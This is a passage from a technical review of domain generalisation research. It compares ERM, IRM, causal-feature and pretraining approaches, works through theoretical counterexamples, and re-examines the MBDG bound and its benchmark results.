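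They then trained small networks with ERM and seven special methods and measured the complexity of each trained network. Accuracy in new domains depended on this complexity, and stopping ERM at different points in training gave a similar range of accuracies. A penalty such as IRM's might therefore help by making the network simpler, whether or not it finds anything invariant. The experiment suggests this explanation, but five random settings per method are too few to establish it.

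The second version provides the limit on other methods. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, which they revised in 2024, study the excess risk, meaning how much worse a trained predictor is than the best one in its class. They ask how small any method can keep it on the hardest problem, and get the answer from two extreme populations:

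- If all domains are identical, the learner has an ordinary problem with $mn$ examples. No method can guarantee an excess risk below the order of $1/\sqrt{mn}$.
- If each domain consists of a single image repeated $m$ times, the learner has only $n$ different images. The limit is then of the order of $1/\sqrt n$.

No method can therefore guarantee a better rate than the order of $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n$ over all problems, and ERM already achieves it. Wang, Wu and Zhang likewise attribute the weak results of special methods to a shortage of training domains, and prove a lower bound on how many domains any method needs.

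The theorem of Gouk and colleagues assumes random domains, covariate shift and average risk. It does not cover ColoredMNIST, where the label probabilities change between domains. A method could also beat ERM by a constant factor, or on every problem that arises in hospitals, without contradicting the theorem, which is about the hardest problem. Gouk and colleagues prove similar limits for domains that are close together and for domains that contain the same inputs in different proportions. In the second case, enough data from one domain can suffice if some predictor in the class makes almost no errors.

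They also describe how a method could need fewer training domains. If every predictor in the class is nearly invariant to the shift before training starts, the method does not have to learn that invariance from the training domains. The improved bound does not apply to a method that uses the training data to search for invariant predictors, as IRM does, but it could apply to one that uses features learned from separate unlabelled data.

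### Tests of causal features

DomainBed compared training methods on images, where nobody can list the causes of a label. In tables of personal data, a researcher can select the causes by hand and test the causal argument more directly. Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

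They consulted published research and a medical practitioner, then sorted each task's features into groups. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, they classed four of the 25 features as *causal*, including education and former smoking. The 17 *arguably causal* features include those four and others that might also be effects of the disease, such as obesity, since insulin treatment can increase weight. Six features, including high blood pressure, were *anti-causal*, meaning that diabetes probably affects them.

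For each group of features they trained a range of models, with 50 tuning trials per method, and selected among them by accuracy in the training domains. The main results used about 42,000 models:

- Using all features gave the best accuracy in both the training and the new domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error.
- The drop in accuracy from training to new domains was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features on seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop on one task, where the model simply predicted the most common label.
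- Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks that had them.
- On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM, V-REx and three related methods did no better than standard models trained on arguably causal features.

Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task, and hardly any beat the full set. The exceptions came from a task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly, and all of them left out the skill the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

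The causal models did worse partly because restricting them to causal features discarded information. In two hospital tasks, the causal group contained five of 7,491 features, and on seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. Even so, the models using all features would have been the better choice on every task. Nastl and Hardt regard their results as evidence against the assumptions of causal theory in data of this kind, not against its theorems.

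### Replies from researchers who defend causal methods

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains. In several tasks, it changed most for features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal. In the income task, these included place of birth and race, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. The causal argument implies stability only when the model includes all the relevant causes, so either the classification was wrong or something unmeasured affected both the features and the label.

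To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from

$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\mathcal N(0,1),$$

with $s=1$ in training. They call $x$ the causal feature and $r$ the non-causal ones, although the equation as written computes $y$ from both. Suppose $x$ and $r$ are independent with mean zero, and $b^\top r$ has variance $v$. A model that uses only $x$ has a mean squared error of $1+v$ in every domain. One that uses everything has an error of 1 if $s$ stays at 1 and $1+4v$ if $s$ becomes −1. Causal features win in this example because the relation reverses. Machlanski and colleagues found little or no such change in the non-causal features of the datasets they re-examined.

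The main explanation offered in *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) is hidden variables. Suppose a treatment helps patients at every hospital, but hospitals with sicker patients use more of it. If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, the pooled data can make the treatment look harmful. In a simulation of this kind, ERM, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned the wrong direction. Extra features can help by standing in for the hidden variable, even if they do not cause the outcome. Summary statistics of each domain's inputs also recovered the right direction, but calculating them for a new hospital requires its unlabelled data.

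Their later slides, *When Shifts Happen* (2026), give accuracies in new domains for Nastl and Hardt's feature groups. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, scored 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all. IRM scored 61.2%, 63.0% and 64.9% with the same groups. Adding features does not always help, since an ordinary neural network scored 73.8% with arguably causal features and 73.3% with all.

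Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, accept that ERM frequently outperforms causal methods on realistic benchmarks. They attribute this to the training domains usually not identifying the invariant features, and to the possibility that those features predict poorly in a particular new domain. They prove that causal knowledge can still help once some labelled target data are available. The learner uses the plentiful source data to train one linear model for each set of features that might be invariant, then uses the target examples to choose among the models.

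This works if the best model beats its rivals by a margin of at least the order of $\log|\mathcal I|/n_Q$, where $|\mathcal I|$ is the number of candidate sets and $n_Q$ the number of target examples. With a smaller margin, no method can reliably benefit from the candidates. In favourable cases with $d$ features, reaching an excess risk of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d$ target examples instead of $d/\epsilon$. For 100 features and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is about 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most where ERM is weakest. But the method needs labelled examples from the target domain, such as slides from a new hospital, so that domain is no longer unseen.

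### What web-scale pretraining has already seen

Researchers now usually start from a network already trained on data from beyond the training domains. Many use CLIP, a type of network trained to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. They then fine-tune it, or continue its training, on the benchmark's data. The web contains many sketches and cartoons, so sketches are no longer an unseen domain, even when the PACS sketches are held out of fine-tuning.

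*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how well CLIP handles drawings, paintings and other renditions when they are removed from its training data. The training images came from LAION, a collection of web images with captions, filtered to leave only natural photographs. A CLIP network trained on these photographs did much worse on renditions than one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION, even though renditions made up only about 8% to 14% of that sample. The difference persisted across dataset sizes. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to renditions therefore came from having seen them in training.

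More varied training data helps even when it includes nothing from the test domain. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with controlled mixtures of domains, training on more varied domains improved accuracy on unseen clipart and sketches. Some domains helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy. Adding data of the wrong kind may therefore not improve a model's accuracy at a new hospital.

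Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied how much fine-tuning adds to what CLIP has already learned. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the pretraining data contained a similar image. It was more closely related to the alignment score, which measures how closely CLIP, before any fine-tuning, matches an image with a caption naming its correct class. From five DomainBed datasets, they discarded the images with the lowest scores, many of which were mislabelled, and those with the highest, which often contained the class name as text. They then used the score to divide the remaining images into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups.

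| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse, mainly on images it already handled well. CLIPood and MIRO avoid this by keeping the network close to its pretrained state, and they beat ERM by about ten points even on poorly aligned images. This is evidence against the claim that ERM does as well as any other method, although Teterwak and colleagues used recommended hyperparameters and did not retune each method. The results do not support learning invariance from the training domains, since CORAL, the method in the table that tries to do so, came last.

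Poorly aligned images are also harder in themselves, since even a network trained on the test domain is 15 points less accurate on them. CLIPood is six points behind that network on well-aligned images and 19 points behind on the others. Most of both gaps comes from the Terra Incognita dataset. Without it, CLIPood is less than one point behind on well-aligned images and about eight behind on the rest. On poorly aligned Terra Incognita images, CLIPood scores 19.9%, against 83.2% for a network whose training data includes the test location. Terra Incognita's images come from wildlife cameras, which resemble hospitals more than sketches do, because each camera, like each hospital, has its own equipment and surroundings.

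### Measured performance without a guarantee

A good benchmark average is weak evidence of how a model will do in the next domain. PACS has four domains, and by the earlier counting argument, passing in four randomly chosen domains would support only the claim that a model passes in at least 47% of all domains. PACS provides even less evidence than that, because its domains were not drawn at random and each result comes from a different network, trained with a different domain held out.

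The theory supporting ERM compares it with other methods, so the theory could hold even if all of them do badly. It also concerns average risk, and a predictor with low average risk can still do badly in some domains, as in the earlier example from Dwork and colleagues.

A larger pretraining set makes it more likely that the network has learned from something like the new hospital's slides, but the hospital cannot confirm this in advance, because an alignment score requires correctly labelled images and an unseen hospital has supplied none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that ERM also rests on an untestable assumption, that training and test data come from the same distribution. A laboratory that wants a guarantee for an ERM network has to get it separately, by certifying the finished network against a stated set of shifts or by testing it at randomly chosen hospitals.

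## Whether training domains determine what holds in unseen ones

Invariance methods assume that a relation which holds across the training hospitals will also hold at the next one. Arjovsky and colleagues proved this for certain linear models, while Toyota and Fukumizu made it a condition of their theorem. Critics have since used simple models to calculate when the assumption fails. In some of these models it fails because the learner has too few training domains, but in others more domains would not help because the training objective allows predictors that are not invariant at all.

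### Counting domains against spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities in every domain. The label sets the averages of two groups of hidden features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2I).$$

The features in $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every domain. The $d_e$ features in $z_e$ are spurious, because $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the domain. The learner receives an image $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ loses no information. It has unlimited data from $E$ training domains, so any failure comes from the training objective and not from small samples.

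If $f$ and the learned representation are both linear and $E>d_e$, the solution of IRM uses only the invariant features and has the lowest possible worst-case risk, except in degenerate cases. In the same linear setting, if $E\le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, the solution uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the ideal invariant predictor.

An example with two spurious features, blueness and brightness, shows why. Suppose that $\mu_e$ is $(2,1)$ at one hospital and $(1,2)$ at another, and that each feature has variance 1. Each feature alone predicts the label differently at the two hospitals, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 at both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal at both, so IRM's constraints permit it. With equally common labels, this classifier is right 98.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one that uses a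 single invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1. A classifier that uses both the sum and the invariant feature is right 99.0% of the time at these two hospitals, but only 6.8% of the time at a third where $\mu_e$ is $(-2,-1)$. Training data from a hospital with $\mu_e=(1,1)$ would have ruled out this combined classifier, because the sum has mean $2y$ there.

Each additional domain removes one such combination. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that a certain number of domains is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. In the model here, the threshold is both sufficient and necessary. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar results for V-REx and related methods, and they expect complex data to have far more spurious features than training domains. By this count, the five hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS could rule out at most four spurious features.

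### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

With a nonlinear representation, even the count of domains stops being a reliable guide. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM and fails on distant domains:

1. Around the average spurious features of each training domain and label, draw a ball large enough to contain nearly all of the corresponding images.
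2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the invariant features. Outside them, let it output all the features.
3. Apply the linear classifier that ERM would choose for all the features.

This predictor matches the ideal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them. In high dimensions, almost no training images fall outside. With 1,000 spurious features, and balls whose squared radius is 1.5 times an image's average squared distance from the centre, the share of images outside is below one in ten trillion. The penalty in IRMv1 shrinks with the square of that share, so no one could detect the problem with a realistic dataset.

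A new domain can lie almost entirely outside the balls. If there are three training domains, and the new domain's average is about 4.2 times as far from theirs as an image typically is from its own domain's average, the theorem implies that the predictor matches ERM on all but about one image in 7,000. If the relation between the spurious features and the label is also strongly reversed, and the training domains are similar enough for ERM to do reasonably well in each, the error rate exceeds about 97%.

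The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out that the construction relies on domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

Networks do exploit a related loophole in IRM, which compares the average label between domains only for feature values that occur in both. If a representation gives each domain its own feature values, there is nothing to compare. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests this on a version of ColoredMNIST. In one training domain 90% of the images have label 1, and in the other only 10% do, so a feature that identifies the domain predicts the label 90% of the time, while the digit predicts it only 75% of the time. Colour helps to identify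 the domain, because most images with label 1 are green in the first and blue in the second. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply when more than 75% of images followed this colour pattern. A network could use the same shortcut if it were trained on images from a cancer ward and a screening clinic with different scanners.

Guo and colleagues improved the results by adding a penalty that makes the features of each class overlap across domains. This is the conditional feature matching described earlier, and it has the same weakness when hospitals see different mixes of early and late tumours.

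### Two bits that separate IRM from IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues reduce ColoredMNIST to two bits to compare IRM with the penalty that researchers use in practice. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in all domains. The colour bit $X_2$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$, which varies between domains. Under the two-level definition of IRM, only two predictors are invariant, one that always outputs zero and one that depends on the digit alone.

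IRMv1 with a very large penalty imposes a weaker condition. For squared error, a predictor $\varphi$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb E[\varphi(X)\,(\varphi(X)-Y)]=0$$

in every training domain. Consider predictors whose output has the sign of the digit bit and size $a$ when digit and colour agree, or $b$ when they disagree. If the digit's error rate is 10%, the condition becomes

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta)+b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)=a(0.9-\beta)+b(\beta-0.1).$$

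Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies the equation at two values of $\beta$ satisfies it at every value. The solutions include the two expected ones, $a=b=0$ and $a=b=0.8$. Two more solutions, which depend on colour, have $a$ and $b$ equal to about 0.956 and 0.294, in either order.

Kamath and colleagues take training domains with $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.25$ and a test domain with $\beta=0.9$. The table gives half the mean squared error.

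| Predictor | $a$ and $b$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.25$ | $\beta=0.9$ (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 and 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, two-level definition | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | 0.96 and 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects a colour-dependent solution because that solution has a lower training loss, and it then does worse than ERM in the test domain. The predictor is not invariant, since when it outputs 0.956, the average label is 0.95 and 0.93 in the training domains but zero in the test domain. Adding training domains does not change which solution IRMv1 selects, as long as colour predicts the wrong label less than about 28% of the time in each domain.

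All three predictors follow the sign of the digit, so they are 90% accurate in every domain, and the failure affects only their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, which is a milder failure than the calculation predicts. With the original error rates, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM.

The same algebra explains why IRMv1 originally succeeded on ColoredMNIST, where the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time. At that error rate, the equation has no colour-dependent solutions of this form. They appear only when the rate is below about 15%. The best-known demonstration of IRMv1 therefore depended on how much label noise its designers had added.

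### Invariance that ends with the training domains

In the two-bit family, any two different domains are enough to identify every invariant predictor, so the problem there is the weaker condition. Kamath and colleagues also prove that an invariance that truly holds across infinitely many training domains can fail in other domains, even if the domains change continuously.

A simple case has domains numbered from 0 to 1. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in every domain up to 1/4, and the agreement then falls steadily to 10%. Even a learner with data from every domain below 1/4 has no evidence that this agreement changes. The two-level definition of IRM gives the wrong answer here, and so would any other method that relied on the same data.

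A smoothness assumption rules this case out. Suppose the probability of every input and label is an analytic function of the domain's number. Like a polynomial, such a function is determined everywhere by its values on any short interval. Kamath and colleagues prove that, with finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two domains are enough to identify all the invariances under the two-level definition. Their proof for the weaker condition behind IRMv1 needs a continuous range of training domains.

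But an analytic curve can be nearly flat over one range and change greatly outside it. If colour agrees with the label with probability $0.8-0.7\theta^{10}$ in domain $\theta$, that probability changes by less than one in a million between $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1/4$, yet falls to 10% at $\theta=1$. The theorem applies, but no laboratory has enough slides to measure the change between 0 and 1/4.

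Sampling noise can also hide real invariances. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in three two-bit domains by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. The only predictor that still satisfied the weaker condition exactly was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty allows for such noise, but the user has to increase it at a suitable rate as the data grow, and nobody has a principled way to choose the penalty.

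A correct list of invariances also does not always determine which one to use. In another of their examples, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. A second does slightly better in the training domains, but its loss approaches 0.50 elsewhere. IRM chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk, so it selects the second.

### When IRM beats ordinary training

IRM has a provable advantage over ERM in some settings. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares them under two kinds of shift.

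The first is covariate shift, with every domain covering the same range of inputs. The average label given the whole input is then the same in every domain, and both methods converge on it if the class of predictors contains it. They need similar amounts of data, and neither has a clear advantage.

In the second, a spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. ERM then keeps using the feature even with unlimited data. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that a version of IRM comes within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the ideal weights using on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples. The theorem also requires the training domains to differ enough from one another. For a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of domains must grow in proportion to $n^p$. With 100 inputs and degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 domains.

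The experiments used four versions of ColoredMNIST. IRM did better than ERM on the three in which colour was an effect of the label, shared a cause with it, or both. In the shared-cause version, IRM's test error was 45%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, while ERM's was 70%. IRM and ERM performed alike on the fourth version, in which the digit determined the label exactly and the experimenters linked colour to the label by selecting which images to include.

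The fourth version may be the closest to pathology. If a pathologist labels a slide from cell shape and ignores its colour, a model that reads the shape perfectly cannot predict the label any better by also using colour. The proved advantage of IRM then does not apply, although a network trained on a finite sample may still learn to use colour.

### Adding an information bottleneck

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study this case, in which the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label. They first prove that it can be impossible to solve. If healthy cells in the training data always have an irregularity score below 4 and tumour cells always score above 6, any cut-off between 4 and 6 fits the data perfectly. If a new hospital then has many cells that score around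 5, no algorithm can determine from the training data which cut-off is right. For linear classification with such a gap, a guarantee therefore requires the training domains to cover the values that the invariant features take in unseen domains.

Even with that coverage, IRM can fail. Suppose the label equals an invariant feature $x_1$, which is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature $x_2$ matches it 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another. The rule "predict 1 if $x_1+0.5x_2$ exceeds 0.75" makes no errors in either domain, or in any number of further domains where $x_2$ is 0 or 1, so it satisfies the constraints of IRM for the 0–1 loss. But if a new scanner produces $x_2=3$, the rule wrongly predicts 1 when $x_1=0$.

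An information bottleneck selects the representation that keeps the least information about the input while still predicting the label. In the 90% domain, the pair $(x_1,x_2)$ carries about 1.47 bits and $x_1$ alone carries 1 bit. Both allow perfect prediction, so the bottleneck selects $x_1$. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the network's output as a substitute for its information content.

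"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that an information bottleneck works in a linear setting where the invariant features are fully informative about the label, with no restriction on the values the spurious features take in new domains. The bottleneck alone is not enough when the invariant features are only partly informative, as in the original ColoredMNIST. For that case, the paper proves a result for regression that combines the bottleneck with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). The result requires more than $2d$ training domains for $d$ inputs, as well as the general position condition of Arjovsky and colleagues. The bottleneck therefore fixes one failure of IRM but does not reduce the number of training domains IRM needs.

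The next table gives error rates on two synthetic classification tests.

| Test | Training domains | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative invariant features | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully informative invariant features | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Partly informative invariant features | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Partly informative invariant features | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

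Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combined method when the user does not know which case applies. But on the first test it lost nearly all of its advantage when the number of domains rose from three to six. They suggest that better tuning could improve similarly weak results on photographs, but that tuning would have to be done without data from the test domain. On the second test, no method worked with three domains and IRM worked best with six, which fits the theory that IRM needs enough domains.

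### Fewer domains through stronger assumptions

A different algorithm can need fewer domains. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study a variant of the Gaussian model above with $d_s$ spurious features. They prove that ERM and IRM both fail unless the number of domains grows at least in proportion to $d_s$. Their algorithm, which repeatedly matches feature distributions across domains, succeeds with high probability when the number grows only with $\log d_s$. Ignoring constants, this could mean about ten domains instead of 1,000 for 1,000 spurious features. The improvement depends on the assumed form of the data.

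Recent papers often state the necessary link between domains as an assumption. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) assumes that new domains come from a common distribution and share an underlying structure with the training ones. The number of training domains then matters as described for random draws. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) assumes a representation for which the label probabilities are the same in all domains, but uses it only to motivate the method. Its guarantees do not depend on that assumption, so they are not evidence that an invariance found in training holds in unseen domains.

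### A check of the bound for model-based domain generalisation

MBDG's optimality guarantee raises the same question. Theorem 5.3 of Robey and colleagues bounds the gap between $P^\star$, the lowest risk of any predictor invariant to the changes in all domains, and $\hat D$, the value of the problem with constraints only on the training domains. No term in the bound depends on the number or variety of training domains, so if the bound were correct, one training domain would be enough for the guarantee.

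A small example contradicts it. The example is a calculation that readers can repeat by hand, not a published finding. Suppose there are two domains. The first leaves images unchanged and the second swaps red and green, and the learner sees only the first. In the unchanged images, the digit indicates the right label 75% of the time and the colour 90%, with independent errors. There are four kinds of image:

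| Label indicated by digit | Label indicated by colour | Share of images | Chance of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% | 96% |
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 35% | 4% |

The predictor $f$ outputs the probability of label 1, and the loss is $|f(x)-Y|$, where $Y$ is 0 or 1. The distance between two predictions is their total variation distance, which here is $|f(x)-f(x')|$. Both assumptions about how domains arise hold, because every image keeps its label when its colour changes. The loss and the distance are bounded and convex, and neither changes abruptly as the predictions change. A table of four numbers can represent every predictor exactly, so the term for the network's flexibility is zero.

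The rest takes three steps:

1. *Constraints for both domains.* An invariant predictor must ignore colour. The best one follows the digit, so $P^\star=25\%$.
2. *Constraints for the training domain only.* The first domain changes nothing, so every predictor satisfies its constraint. The best one follows colour, and $\hat D$ approaches 10% as the number of examples grows.
3. *The bound.* With a margin $\gamma$, the best predictor follows the digit but moves its prediction by $\gamma$ towards colour on the 30% of images where the two disagree. This lowers the risk by $0.3\times0.5\times\gamma$, so $P^\star(\gamma)=0.25-0.15\gamma$ and the constant $L$ is 0.15. At the default margin of 0.025, the bound allows a gap of less than 0.4 percentage points, plus a sampling error that vanishes with more data.

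The actual gap is 15 points, and no amount of data from the first domain reduces it.

The faulty step is in Appendix B.4, where Robey and colleagues compare an optimal predictor that satisfies the constraints for all domains with one that satisfies only those for the training domains. Their inequality (95) requires the first to have no more risk than the second. But adding constraints can never lower a minimum, and in this example it raises the risk from 10% to about 25%. The bound in their convergence theorem also fails here, because it too compares $P^\star$ with a quantity computed from the training domains.

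An extra assumption repairs the bound. Suppose that any predictor whose average change is at most $\gamma$ in every training domain has an average change of at most $\gamma+\eta$ in every domain. The training problem then cannot have a lower optimum than $P^\star(\gamma+\eta)$, and the bound holds with an added term $L\eta$. In the example, the colour rule does not change in the first domain and changes by 1 in the second, so $\gamma+\eta=1$. The repaired bound allows a gap of 0.15, which equals the true gap. The bound now depends on the variety of the training domains, because $\eta$ is small only if they already contain the kinds of change that occur elsewhere.

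The error affects the theorem more than the algorithm, which imposes constraints for the styles that MUNIT generates. These styles may go beyond the differences between training domains. The guarantee would be justified if they included every change an unseen hospital could introduce.

### What would settle the question in an application

A laboratory first needs to know how hospitals can differ. Suppose the chemistry limits the differences to the strengths of three stains, and a linear model of the kind Rosenfeld and colleagues study describes their effects. Data from four hospitals with suitably different stain strengths could then identify the invariant predictor. If scanners also matter, data from forty hospitals with the same scanner might not be enough. The laboratory would have to justify its list of differences from knowledge of the equipment and patients, because the training data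 cannot reveal a factor that never varied.

Holding out one of the training hospitals partly tests the assumption that a relation is stable across hospitals. If the relation changes at the held-out hospital, the assumption is wrong. If it holds, this supports claims about other hospitals only to the extent that the held-out one is a random draw, and a single success is weak evidence.

Labelled slides from the new hospital would test the relation directly. For a planned change of equipment, the laboratory can create the new domain itself by scanning old slides with known diagnoses on the new machine, then check whether the predictions change.

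## Whether benchmark gains come from invariance

MBDG can work in practice despite the error in its theorem. In 2021, Robey and colleagues reported gains of more than 20 percentage points over earlier methods on two benchmarks. These gains could come from invariance, but they could also come from the extra images that MBDG generates, poor tuning of the competing methods, or test domains that happen to suit MBDG.

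### MBDG's results of 2021

The table gives average accuracy in new domains.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | Best method other than MBDG | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17-WILDS (tumour images) | 73.3% | 60.9% | 73.3% (ERM) | 94.8% |
| FMoW-WILDS (land use in satellite images) | 51.3% | 51.1% | 51.3% (ERM) | 52.3% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.7% (MTL) | 85.6% |
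| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.2% | 76.3% | 78.7% (CORAL) | 77.9% |
| ColoredMNIST | 36.7% | 40.3% | 40.7% (DANN) | 68.5% |

In Camelyon17-WILDS, the training images came from three hospitals, the labelled images for tuning from a fourth, and the test images from a fifth. Robey and colleagues trained MBDG ten times and took the other methods' scores from Koh and colleagues, who had used the same type of network and the same tuning search. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 9.9 points for ERM, 15.3 for IRM and 0.4 for MBDG. An ERM run two standard deviations above the average would score about 93%, so part of MBDG's advantage is that it rarely produces a bad network.

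Robey and colleagues reran ERM and IRM themselves, ten times each, on FMoW-WILDS, which has about 500,000 images. The gain of one point is small, but the standard deviations are only about half a point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

MBDG's gain over ERM on PACS comes mostly from the sketches, where MBDG scored 85.2% and ERM 74.8%. MBDG was 2.5 points better on cartoons, 2.6 points worse on paintings and about equal on photographs. On VLCS it scored slightly above ERM but below CORAL.

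### Augmentation, penalty and constraint on ColoredMNIST

Robey and colleagues also tested three variants of MBDG on ColoredMNIST. All three recolour digits with the same kind of generator but use the generated images differently. In the next table, "labelled copies" means that the network also trains on the generated images with their original labels. The penalty applies when the network's prediction changes between an image and its generated version.

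| Method | +90% hidden | +80% hidden | −90% hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Labelled copies only | 72.0% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 48.3% |
| Labelled copies and a fixed penalty | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% | 58.1% |
| Labelled copies and an adjustable penalty | 72.7% | 71.4% | 33.2% | 59.0% |
| Adjustable penalty only (MBDG) | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

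A classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75%, and MBDG's average is close to that limit. The results for the separate domains don't support the conclusion that augmentation, a penalty and an adjustable multiplier each add about ten points, although the averages suggest it.

ERM does no better than guessing in the first two columns, probably because of the tuning rule. Robey and colleagues tuned every method by leaving out one training domain at a time. When the +90% domain is hidden, this means training on the +80% domain and validating on the −90% domain, or the reverse. A colour rule learned in one of these is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other, so the tuning rule favours a network that has learned nothing and scores 50%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned on validation images from the training domains instead, ERM averaged 52.0%. Nearly half of MBDG's 31.8-point lead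 over ERM could therefore come from the tuning rule.

The −90% domain is the informative test, because using colour improves accuracy in both training domains but lowers it in the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) confirms this domain's importance by adding a fourth domain to the benchmark. With a +70% domain added, the methods' worst accuracy was still far below their median accuracy. With a −80% domain added, the two were much closer, because the training data included a domain where colour correlates with the label in the same direction as in the −90% domain. MBDG reached 63.5% in the −90% domain without training on a similar domain, which is good evidence that its constraint removed most of the network's reliance on colour.

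Robey and colleagues credit the adjustable multiplier for MBDG's lead over the fixed penalty, but the two methods also differ in their use of labelled copies. When both methods use labelled copies, making the penalty adjustable raises the average by only 0.9 points. Dropping the labelled copies then raises it by another 9.5 points, and all of that gain is in the −90% domain.

The harm from labelled copies is surprising. If the generator gave each digit a random colour, the digit rule would be more accurate than the colour rule on the combined data, and augmentation alone should approach 75% accuracy, but it reached only 22.5%. Colour remains the better predictor on the combined data as long as fewer than about 29% of the generated images have changed colour, so the generator may often have returned a digit in its original colour.

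A constraint can work even with such a generator. If only one generated image in five changes colour, and the network assigns 85% probability to the label that the colour indicates, the KL divergence between its predictions is 1.21 when the colour changes and zero otherwise, or about 0.24 on average. This is nearly ten times the default margin of 0.025, so the multiplier keeps rising until the network relies much less on colour. Robey and colleagues observed this rise when the −90% domain was hidden. In the other two cases, the network met the constraint early and the multiplier fell to zero.

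Tuning may have added to the difference. With the −90% domain hidden, the tuning rule favours networks that rely on colour, so it also favours a fixed penalty too weak to prevent this. The variant with labelled copies and an adjustable penalty should also have met its constraint, but it scored 33.2%, which neither explanation accounts for.

MBDG's ColoredMNIST result is evidence for the algorithm but not for the theorem, because the dataset violates the theorem's covariate-shift assumption. The algorithm still works there because it needs only a generator that changes the colour and preserves the digit's shape, and a digit that predicts the label equally well in every domain.

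### Stain colour on Camelyon17

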